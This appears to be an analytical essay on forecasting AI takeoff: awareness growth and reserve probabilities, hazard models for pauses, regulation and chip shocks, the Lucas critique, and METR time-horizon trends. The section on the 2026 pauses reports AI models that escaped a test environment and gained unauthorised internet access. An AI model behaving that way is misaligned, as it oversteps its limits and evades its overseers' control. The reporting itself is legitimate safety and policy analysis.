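Someone may eventually identify a factor that the reserve was meant to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors must add to the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. Philosophers call this awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning, in which evidence changes the probability of a possibility already under consideration.

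In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when someone thinks of a new possibility, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility gets some probability, and the old ones keep their ratios to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a shortage of data being the main limit on AI progress and 40% to a shortage of chips. She then thinks of a third possible limit, experiments that have to run in sequence. If she gives it 20%, data falls to 48% and chips to 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

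The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that the rule leaves the new distribution partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow it down. The original version also doesn't allow for a discovery that rules out something the forecaster had believed possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised it to cover that case.

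Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people often break the rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed. Their scientific example is special relativity. Hearing of the theory changed how plausible physicists found different claims about the speed of light that they had already considered.

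In both examples, the thinker adds a possibility that was missing altogether. In their third example, the thinker only makes a finer distinction. You are wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. You then realise that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, even though your old categories already covered every film you can now imagine.

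One reply from defenders of the rule is that the apparently old claims have changed, so that "the speed of light is the same for every observer" was a different proposition before physicists had heard of relativity. Steele and Stefánsson think this saves the rule but makes it much less interesting. Another reply is that the cinema-goer was merely correcting sloppy reasoning, since the owner's character was known all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the inference also needed the idea that film language varies in difficulty, which was missing.

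The most useful reply splits the change into two steps. The thinker first assigns some probability to the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then revises those ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be spontaneous, because no new evidence arrives after the first. That is a fair objection to the reply as a description of how people think, but it matters less for a published forecast. A forecaster who records both steps shows readers how much of the change came from adding the new possibility and how much from rethinking the old evidence.

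Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but divides them differently. He thinks counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani show that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can have any rule for assigning probabilities to the new set. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt about one's prior can produce changes in belief that look like violations of reverse Bayesianism. He suggests a version of reverse Bayesianism that lets someone drop the old prior entirely after thinking of something new.

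The rule is safest when the new hypothesis excludes the old ones and doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The three rival limits on AI progress nearly meet both conditions. But our forecaster might have thought chips were probably scarce because experiments at AI companies take weeks. The idea that some experiments have to run in sequence would explain the delay even if chips were plentiful, so scarcity should become less likely relative to plenty, just as the affair became less likely relative to friendship.

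The probabilities of different forecast dates are even less likely to keep their ratios, because a new mechanism usually favours some dates over others. For example, the AI Futures Project noticed that its April 2025 model had ignored diminishing returns, and this discovery changed the odds of a superhuman coder arriving in 2027 rather than 2032.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a person can have a coherent belief about a catch-all. Defining "everything else" seems to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones. They concede that this objection may rule out too much, since people have opinions about many things they can't describe precisely. The objection is even weaker against the reserve in the 27% calculation, because "This model is not accurate enough to tell whether takeoff will be fast" is a clear claim, and events could show it to be true before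 anyone knew why.

### The argument from scientists' past failures

The history of science is a reason to keep the reserve above zero. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Votsis, reviewing the book, calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. If past scientists were usually missing a serious rival, today's scientists probably are too.

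Stanford aimed the argument at scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, says it combines two older challenges. One is that the evidence never singles out one theory, and the other is the pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past theories that present ones will fail too. A realist can answer that new theories often preserve the successful parts of old ones, so an unconceived alternative need not overturn what we already know. This is a reasonable defence of a theory, but a forecast can fail even when the theory behind it survives. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, for example, did not survive the discovery of radioactivity, although the theory of heat conduction he based it on did.

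Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, had previously called the pessimistic induction the most powerful argument against realism, because its claims about history are plausible. Realists commonly reply to such arguments that methods and instruments improve, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to those of later ones. This reply works better for chemistry than for takeoff modelling, because few people build takeoff models, the models are only a few years old, and nobody has yet seen a takeoff to check them against.

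Another objection fits takeoff forecasting much better. In *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Greg Frost-Arnold points out that many discarded theories had rivals that people had already thought of, so Stanford's argument omits much of the best historical evidence against realism. Diminishing returns, the clearest omission in the April 2025 timelines model, were also a known idea at the time. Someone could have identified the resulting error in an afternoon by studying the equations of Davidson's earlier model, whereas a reserved probability would have covered it only vaguely.

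None of this determines how large the reserve should be. Ord and colleagues suggest using the rate at which journals retract papers as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. They cite an estimate of between 0.1% and 1%, assuming that all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The corrections to the April 2025 model showed that this bound is far too low to be useful for a takeoff model. Taking Stanford's argument as seriously as possible might suggest a reserve close to 100%, but then the model would hardly affect the forecast. Shimony warned against this kind of doubt in a different setting, arguing that scepticism has blocked inquiry if suspicion of unspecified biases can undermine every attempt to check a hypothesis. A forecaster who keeps a large reserve should be prepared to shrink it when the model makes risky predictions that come true.

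### Which way does an unknown factor push?

Ord and colleagues concede that, in general, extra uncertainty could lower the probability of an event as easily as raise it. Their own cases are exceptions because the reports put the risk so close to zero that almost any other value would be higher. Likewise, a reserve nearly always lowers a 99% forecast, but it could move a 30% forecast of a fast takeoff in either direction.

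Even in their accelerator example, finding a flaw did not raise the published risk. A safety analysis for an American accelerator considered strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions. Years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet no matter how dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

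A reserve can widen a forecast without shifting it earlier or later. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives before 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2045. A forecaster who holds a 20% reserve and divides it equally between these two periods gets 18% for each. The median doesn't change, which is appropriate if the forecaster thinks the model has missed something but has no idea what.

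Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder later. The group's own revisions have given only mixed support for adjusting in that direction.

The 15% in the original calculation therefore has to come from outside the model. It might be what the forecaster believed before building the model, or how often other technologies have taken off quickly. Publishing it separately lets readers substitute their own number. Someone who expects the missing factor to speed up takeoff might use 45% instead. With the same 20% reserve, this raises the total from 27% to 33%, which is above the model's 30% rather than below it.

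## Can pauses, regulation and war be treated as a fixed chance per year?

Takeoff models leave out some familiar factors. A company might pause training, a government might pass a law, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. The simplest way to include such events is to give every simulated year the same chance of an interruption, say 10%, and delay takeoff whenever one occurs.

Over four years, the chance of at least one interruption is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. If the yearly chance instead rises from 1% to 3%, 8% and 26%, the total is almost the same, at 34.6%. But the first interruption tends to come at a very different time:

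| Year | First interruption, constant 10% | First interruption, rising chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 23.0% |
| Total | 34.4% | 34.6% |

The fourth year accounts for 21% of the total chance of an interruption on the constant path and 66% on the rising one. This difference doesn't affect the chance of an interruption within four years, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects companies to automate coding at the end of the second year, because the chance of an interruption before then is 19% on the constant path and 4% on the rising one.

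A forecaster could enter the four rising numbers into a model as a schedule, without adding an equation. The model's structure changes only when the chance depends on what AI is doing in that particular run. Suppose the four chances belong to four levels of AI capability, and each applies once, when AI reaches that level. A slow takeoff reaches one level a year and a fast one reaches two. After two years, interruptions have hit 35% of the fast runs and 4% of the slow ones. With a constant yearly chance, they would have hit 19% of both. If fast and slow takeoffs were equally likely at the start, fast ones now make up about 40% of the uninterrupted runs, compared with half under the constant chance.

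The link could also run the other way, with fast takeoffs escaping regulation more often than slow ones. If a legislature needs a year to respond to a warning, a takeoff that passes all four levels in six months is over before any law takes effect. A constant yearly chance cannot represent either effect, because it is the same for a company with superhuman AI researchers as for one with a mediocre coding assistant.

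Statisticians call the chance of an event in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet, the hazard. A modeller could write

hazard = h × e^(k × capability)

where k = 0 gives the constant, a positive k makes interruptions more likely as AI improves, and a negative k makes them less likely. The model also needs a rule for how an interruption slows AI down, since slower progress then keeps the hazard lower for longer.

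### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026, mostly after AI systems acted outside their authorised limits during tests or training. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traced the slowdown to an unreleased model that escaped its test environment. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

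OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

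Meanwhile, company leaders began to call for slower progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as the Associated Press reported. The accord deals more with how companies should supervise their work than with how fast they should go, so it is weak evidence of a coming slowdown.

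The most recent delay began in November, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei also outlined a possible law. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Also on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

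A forecaster who counted every one of these events would get a yearly chance close to 100%, while one who counted only government bans would find none. Forecasters therefore need to define how long an interruption has to last and whom it has to stop before they can estimate a yearly chance. Short pauses are now common enough to model as a steady slowdown. If a company loses six weeks of every year, progress takes about 13% longer, and a doubling time of four months becomes four and a half. Averaging works here because no single pause matters much. A two-year moratorium either happens or doesn't, so it would not work to spread its effect across every year in the same way.

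Even the 13% is probably too high for the whole industry. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which makes up for part of the delay. Rivals also keep working. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also limits how much one company's pause can delay the frontier. If the leader stops for six months and a rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by only three months. A model that follows a single leading project can't calculate this delay without a variable for the company in second place.

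Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up even six weeks. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. Another thought the announcement was more than a delay, partly because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. UA.News reports that dozens have moved so far, with more than 100 to follow. If those figures are right, Anthropic is giving up some progress, but the staffing change may slow it for much longer than the pause and by an amount that is harder to measure.

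The stated reasons for the pauses support treating the chance of a pause in a given year as rising with AI capability. OpenAI said in August that developing and testing AI internally becomes riskier as the systems become more capable. Anthropic's November delay suggests that a company may also act without an incident of its own. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. He wanted a higher standard for the next generation of models.

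Still, a few months at two companies cannot establish a curve. Capability, public alarm and the number of known incidents all rose together in 2026, so the record would look much the same whichever of them was responsible. The political calendar also matters. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift while calls for restrictions were growing. That shift would have come on the same date even if AI had been much weaker.

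There are also reasons to expect the hazard to fall at some point. As more money and customers depend on AI, each week of delay costs more. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. UNN attributes the modest length of one of Anthropic's new safety measures to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

### Rules that depend on capability

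The proposals of November 2026 would tie interruptions to capability by law. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his plan would let regulators block a company from training or deploying a model past a threshold unless safety had improved to match. He gave no values for the thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

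OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards such thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well an AI model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Under either plan, the date of an interruption would depend on how quickly AI reached a threshold and whether the safety work was ready by then. A takeoff model would therefore need a variable for progress in safety, which a fixed yearly chance of interruption leaves out.

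A fixed chance per year describes Amodei's proposed waiting period even less well, because the wait would be certain and would recur with every generation of models. A company could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of the next generation for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Even if training took no time, a chain of models in which each helps to build the next could go through only four to six generations a year. This would hardly affect today's companies, but it would limit the speed of the fastest takeoffs.

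Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If a generation takes six months, the wait adds at most 8%. If AI eventually shortens a generation to a month, the same wait could add nearly half. The actual delay would be smaller because staff could keep working with the previous model. The wait would limit progress to 26 generations a year, which is far too high a limit to prevent an extremely fast takeoff.

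The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would follow once AI began to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. He is right about the direct delay, though Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step that Anthropic may lengthen.

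### Forecasting only the case without a slowdown

The AI Futures Project has stopped trying to include interruptions in its forecasts. In its August 2026 update, it said that the forecasts now hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Supplementary documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

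Two forecasters who agreed completely about the technology could therefore have published different dates, because one expected government intervention and the other left it out. The new condition removes that confusion. The group also thinks this kind of forecast is more informative than one that weighs various levels of slowdown. That seems right for a government deciding whether to intervene. If the published date already allowed for likely regulation, it would be later, and the government might conclude from it that regulation was unnecessary.

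But it is hard to tell when the condition has failed. The group published its update on 16 August, and OpenAI announced its two-week pause two days later, so development was already going slower than technically feasible. The group's November forecast made an exception only for a "substantial" deliberate slowdown. A two-week pause presumably doesn't count, but a six-week delay at a leading company might. Without a definition of "substantial", a forecaster whose date passes uneventfully can blame the slowdown, and critics can call that an excuse. Forecasters could prevent some of these disputes by stating in advance how much a pause of a given length should move their date.

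A reader who wants an unconditional date needs three more things, namely the chance of a slowdown, the forecast if one occurs, and the connection between slowdowns and the speed of the technology. The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose it is equally likely that companies could build superintelligence by 2028 or only by 2034. People step in to slow AI down in 60% of the fast futures, because progress frightens them, and in 20% of the slow ones. If every slowdown pushes the date past 2028, the chance of superintelligence by 2028 is

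50% × 40% = 20%.

A reader who has only the published conditional forecast of 50% for 2028 might multiply it by 60%, the chance of no slowdown averaged over both futures, and get 30%. The right answer is 20%. The reader's estimate is too high because slowdowns occur mainly in the futures with early dates.

The same example shows that "if nobody slows AI down" can mean two things. A modeller who switches off all slowdowns finds that half the runs reach superintelligence by 2028. Someone who looks only at futures without a slowdown finds that a third of them do, because most fast futures had a slowdown and are excluded. The AI Futures Project's model switches slowdowns off, so its forecast describes what the technology would allow. If 2027 passes without new laws, that will be slight evidence that progress has been slower than feared.

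Readers can use the group's simulation of training runs to estimate roughly how much a limit on computing power would delay superintelligence, but they need another source for the chance that anyone adopts such a limit.

### A chip shortage caused by a crisis over Taiwan

A sudden loss of chip supply is much easier to add to a takeoff model than a new law. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop deliveries of new chips almost everywhere. The chips already in data centres would keep working. The AI Futures Model takes growth in computing power as an input, so a modeller can enter lower numbers and run the same equations.

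Suppose a milestone needs eight more doublings of effective compute, and that more chips and better software each supply one doubling a year, so the milestone is four years away. If chip deliveries stop after the first year and resume two years later, software alone adds two doublings during the gap, and the milestone arrives after five years. If software also improves at half speed during the gap, because companies can't expand their experiments, the milestone arrives after five and a half years. In this example, a two-year shock therefore delays the milestone by twelve to eighteen months, provided the chip supply grows at its old rate afterwards.

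A constant yearly chance is also more defensible for this event than for a pause, because earthquakes have nothing to do with AI and the dispute over Taiwan is much older than current AI technology. With a 3% chance each year, about 11% of four-year runs would include a shock. But if AI makes the conflict more likely, for example because China fears that the United States is about to gain a decisive lead, the yearly chance would rise with AI capability and should not be modeled as constant.

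A war would also affect AI development in ways besides reducing the chip supply. A government might take over its leading AI companies, move their researchers to military projects or lift restrictions in order to win. Some of these actions would speed up AI and others would slow it down. The modeller could represent the lost chips with a lower input but would still need to decide, outside the model, how the companies would behave. It is also unclear whether a forecast for development "as fast as is technically feasible" applies during a blockade. The group's example of what this condition excludes is government intervention to slow AI down, and a blockade may not count as that.

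### The Lucas critique

People's behaviour also makes the effects of peacetime policies hard to predict. The American economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had used relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies, but those relationships depended on decisions people had made under the old policies. A new policy changes what people expect, so they decide differently, and the estimated relationship shifts.

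The standard example is inflation. In some periods, high inflation had gone together with low unemployment, so a government might have hoped to keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and companies expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit to employment disappears. The old data were accurate, but they described people who had not expected the policy.

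Takeoff models contain many numbers of this kind, such as the share of its chips that a company uses for research. If a company that splits its chips equally between research and customers lost half of them, it could turn its customers away and continue research at full speed for a while, or it could protect its revenue and stop research altogether. A modeller who assumed that the shares would stay the same would predict that research loses half its chips, but the loss could be anything from none to all of them.

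A waiting period would also change how companies behave. Amodei's rule applies after a company has trained a model that advances the frontier, so companies would have a reason to release improvements in smaller steps or to argue that a new model did not count. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of already having written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it actually uses. Whether or not that is fair, a forecaster should not assume that a rule will cause as much delay as its text requires.

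Lucas thought that economists should model the decisions themselves, using quantities that don't change when policy does, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In a takeoff model, fairly good candidates include the compute needed to train a given AI with known methods and β, which measures how quickly new software ideas become harder to find. Investment growth is a poor candidate because investors would react at once to a cap on training. Modelling their reaction would require equations for profits, expectations and competition between companies, and nobody has much data to estimate them with.

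The critique does not specify how large the shift will be. Companies have experienced small changes in chip prices and export rules, and relationships estimated in those years may still predict the effects of a slightly stricter rule. They are much less useful for predicting the effects of a worldwide limit on training, which no company has faced.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change behaviour, just as a policy can. Suppose superintelligence would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody published a forecast, but governments respond to forecasts by slowing AI down, so that every ten percentage points in the published figure lower the true chance by five. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 30%. Publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, so 40% is the only forecast that would still be correct after governments responded to it.

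Sometimes no published forecast can be correct once governments react to it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening unless governments pass a law that cuts the chance to 20%, and they pass it only if the published forecast exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so every forecast is wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast is possible if people's reaction changes continuously with the forecast, but in this example the reaction jumps at 50%.

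The AI Futures Project avoids most of this difficulty by forecasting the case without a slowdown. That forecast doesn't change if it alarms governments into slowing AI development. It can still be self-fulfilling, because an early date may lead investors to buy chips or a rival country to hurry, and either would speed up the technology.

The AI Futures Project hopes to influence policy. According to its blog, it published proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Any effect of its forecasts is much harder to show. The companies that paused in 2026 cited security incidents and their own standards, and they could see the pace of AI progress without a forecasting model.

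*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group published in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to slow AI down, and people handing over control to AI systems in 2040. The group paid a consultant to criticise its draft and asked him to publish his remaining objections at the launch. He argued that the scenario concentrates on rivalry between the two countries and neglects politics within them. Central to his criticism was a warning that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because influential people who treat a race as the natural course of events help to bring it about.

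He expects AI to cause serious disruption inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious. In the United States, Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them as social media companies did, while Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders worry about keeping control of their own population. He also advised the group to remove every date after the agreement, because the pace from then on would depend on voters and alignment research, which no one can predict so far ahead.

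Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the criticisms but rejected the further claim that the group had uncritically accepted the idea of a sharp takeoff. The scenario does mention, only in an aside, a version of the plan that begins with domestic measures, and the group's proposals for American regulation followed within a month. The charge of neglect therefore applies more to the main story of *AI 2040* than to the group's work as a whole.

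Much of the disagreement is about the speed of takeoff. The consultant expects the AI industry to gain power gradually over ten or twenty years, giving voters time to notice and respond. He points out that AI has so far changed the world much less than its test scores suggested it would. Kokotajlo answers that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that this is probably its most important effect. But this happens inside a few companies. If AI automates research there before many people lose their jobs to it, a hazard that depends on AI's abilities will be high while one that depends on public disruption is still low. A model would need to track both to estimate whether politicians are likely to act in time.

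## What if the technology changes, or the measure the model relies on stops working?

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different jobs. They assumed that what a computer can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every situation it might face. Deep learning overturned this assumption within a few years. Large neural networks trained on examples now do many tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for.

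Frey and Osborne expected machine learning to reach some non-routine work. They extended experts' judgements on 70 occupations to 702, using traits such as how much originality or persuasion each job needs. They could have changed the weight of any trait, but no parameter represented how people make software, so no adjustment could have captured the shift from writing rules to learning from examples.

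Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters keep making the mistake of judging AI's future by what it can do now. In the mid-2010s, when most AI systems sorted and predicted things, some economists described the future of AI as cheap prediction, but chatbots and image generators followed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do doesn't include programming, mathematics or question answering. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the better way to forecast progress on tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but works poorly for tasks it can't do at all.

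For those tasks Erdil reasons from the human brain, which proves that a good enough learning algorithm exists. He assumes that finding one takes between 10³⁰ computer operations, the most that people may have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If each power of ten is equally likely and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for doubts about the model. Although the estimate doesn't rely on how today's AI works, it depends entirely on treating the powers of ten as equally likely.

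AI already does coding, so by Erdil's rule, extrapolation is much better suited to forecasting the automation of coding than the later stages of takeoff. But even the coding trend has changed speed, and forecasters disagree about why.

### Three readings of the faster trend

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every four months from 2024 onwards. *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a change from roughly threefold to tenfold growth a year.

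A small part of the change came from the measurement. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. The new doubling time was within the old one's margin of error, and other benchmarks had sped up too, so the acceleration was probably real.

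One explanation is superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. AI now does much worse on long tasks than on short ones. Lifland told AXRP that if growth is superexponential, he would also expect this gap to narrow as AI acquires general skills for long projects, such as noticing its own mistakes. He thought the gap was perhaps not narrowing yet.

A temporary boost is another possible explanation. In 2024 companies began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its training compute this way can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation in December 2025, partly because he saw no theoretical reason for the other benchmarks to grow superexponentially. He expected growth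 to start slowing around then. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

Or reinforcement learning may have been a new paradigm that changed the slope, in which case horizons will keep doubling every four months until something else changes the slope.

With Kokotajlo's parameters of December 2025, the choice had a large effect on the date of the Automated Coder (AC):

| Growth of the time horizon | AC arrives |
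|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 |
| Exponential, doubling every four months | 2030 |
| Exponential, with his other parameters unchanged | 2034 |

The last row is closest to a temporary boost, although his doubling time was then 5.5 months rather than the long-run seven. He doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed, because someone who rejects superexponential growth would probably also change the horizon that AC requires.

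The data can't yet settle this, as a small calculation shows. A horizon of 16 hours must double eight times to reach 4,096 hours, or about two working years. At a steady four months per doubling, that takes 32 months. If growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, it takes 23 months. If the four-month doubling time lasts one more year and then returns to seven months, it takes 47 months. But after the first year, the horizon is 128 hours in the steady and temporary cases and about 167 hours in the superexponential case. METR's margin of error for a single AI system has been far wider than that difference.

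Evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that the boost simply faded. Three months after Kokotajlo predicted a slowdown, the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months. METR's November study of Anthropic used a different measure, the company's own index of benchmark scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on that index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had been before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

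But METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI speeding up research. Takeoff models already include that process, so the finding doesn't establish superexponential growth or a new paradigm. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it was.

Even the shape of the acceleration depends on which systems you count. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points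 a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

### A yearly chance that the slope changes

Kokotajlo also considered giving new paradigms a percentage chance per year of changing the slope. Statisticians call this a jump process. In each simulated year, the computer draws a random number to decide whether a new paradigm arrives. If one does, the computer draws a second number and multiplies the pace at which the horizon doubles by it. The new pace lasts until the next jump.

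Suppose that AC is twelve doublings away and AI makes three a year. At the end of each year there is a 20% chance of a new paradigm that doubles the pace, and at most one arrives:

| New paradigm arrives | Probability | Years until AC |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 20% | 2.5 |
| After two years | 16% | 3 |
| After three years | 12.8% | 3.5 |
| Not before AC | 51.2% | 4 |

Adding jumps leaves the median at four years but gives AC a 36% chance of arriving within three years, which was impossible without them. A wider prior on the doubling time could give the same spread of dates, but in its fast runs horizons would have to double faster from the start, which recent data may already contradict. A run with a jump can match the data so far and still speed up later.

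If jumps can repeat, the average pace in this example grows by 20% a year, because a fifth of the runs double their pace each year. The average therefore looks like smooth acceleration, although growth in each run is exponential between jumps. But no run reaches an infinite horizon, which Kokotajlo expects AI to have eventually. He suggested letting the horizon jump straight to infinity on an uncertain date instead.

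The yearly chance of a jump is very hard to estimate. Forecasters have seen one in about six years of data if the 2024 change was lasting, and none if it was a temporary boost. With one jump, and assuming that jumps arrive at a constant rate, a standard 95% interval for the chance of at least one in a given year runs from about 0.4% to 60%. Forecasters could also count earlier breakthroughs, such as the rise of deep learning around 2012, but METR's series doesn't go back that far, so nobody knows how much those changed its slope.

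The size of a jump is no easier to estimate. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the pace by 1.75, but one example is almost no help in predicting the next. A breakthrough might also raise the horizon once without changing the slope. A sudden gain worth three doublings would bring every later milestone forward by a year at today's pace, whereas doubling the slope would halve the remaining wait. The chance of a breakthrough may also change over time. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms soon after AI begins to speed up research dramatically, so a modeller who agrees with him would have to make that chance depend on research effort.

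### Limits that a new paradigm might have to overcome

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about what current AI can't do, but he finds two limits plausible. One is data efficiency, or how much an AI learns from each example. The other is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job after training. He thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, though he was unsure how much progress there had been.

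He also doubted that automating AI research requires either. A company could regularly retrain an AI on what thousands of its copies learn at work, and the copies could keep extensive notes in files. This might make up for each copy learning slowly.

If continual learning turns out to be necessary, a longer doubling time is a poor substitute for it, because AC would then arrive on the later of two dates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI reaches the required coding level by the end of 2029, and an independent 50% chance that someone has solved continual learning by then. If AC needs both, the chance of AC by that date is 25%. A forecaster who thinks it 40% likely that AC needs both should say

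0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%.

The extra structure is only one more date, but the forecaster has to guess its distribution and the 40%.

A shortage of data is more likely to slow progress gradually. Lifland expects it to matter mainly where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data (AI-generated training material). METR found no evidence at Anthropic that data, algorithms or compute would be a serious obstacle over the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

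METR's usual tasks would reveal little about continual learning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, says they are self-contained, so that a newcomer can do them without knowing the project. An AI that never learns on the job is much less disadvantaged on such a task than in a job where people build up knowledge over months.

### The ceiling of METR's measure

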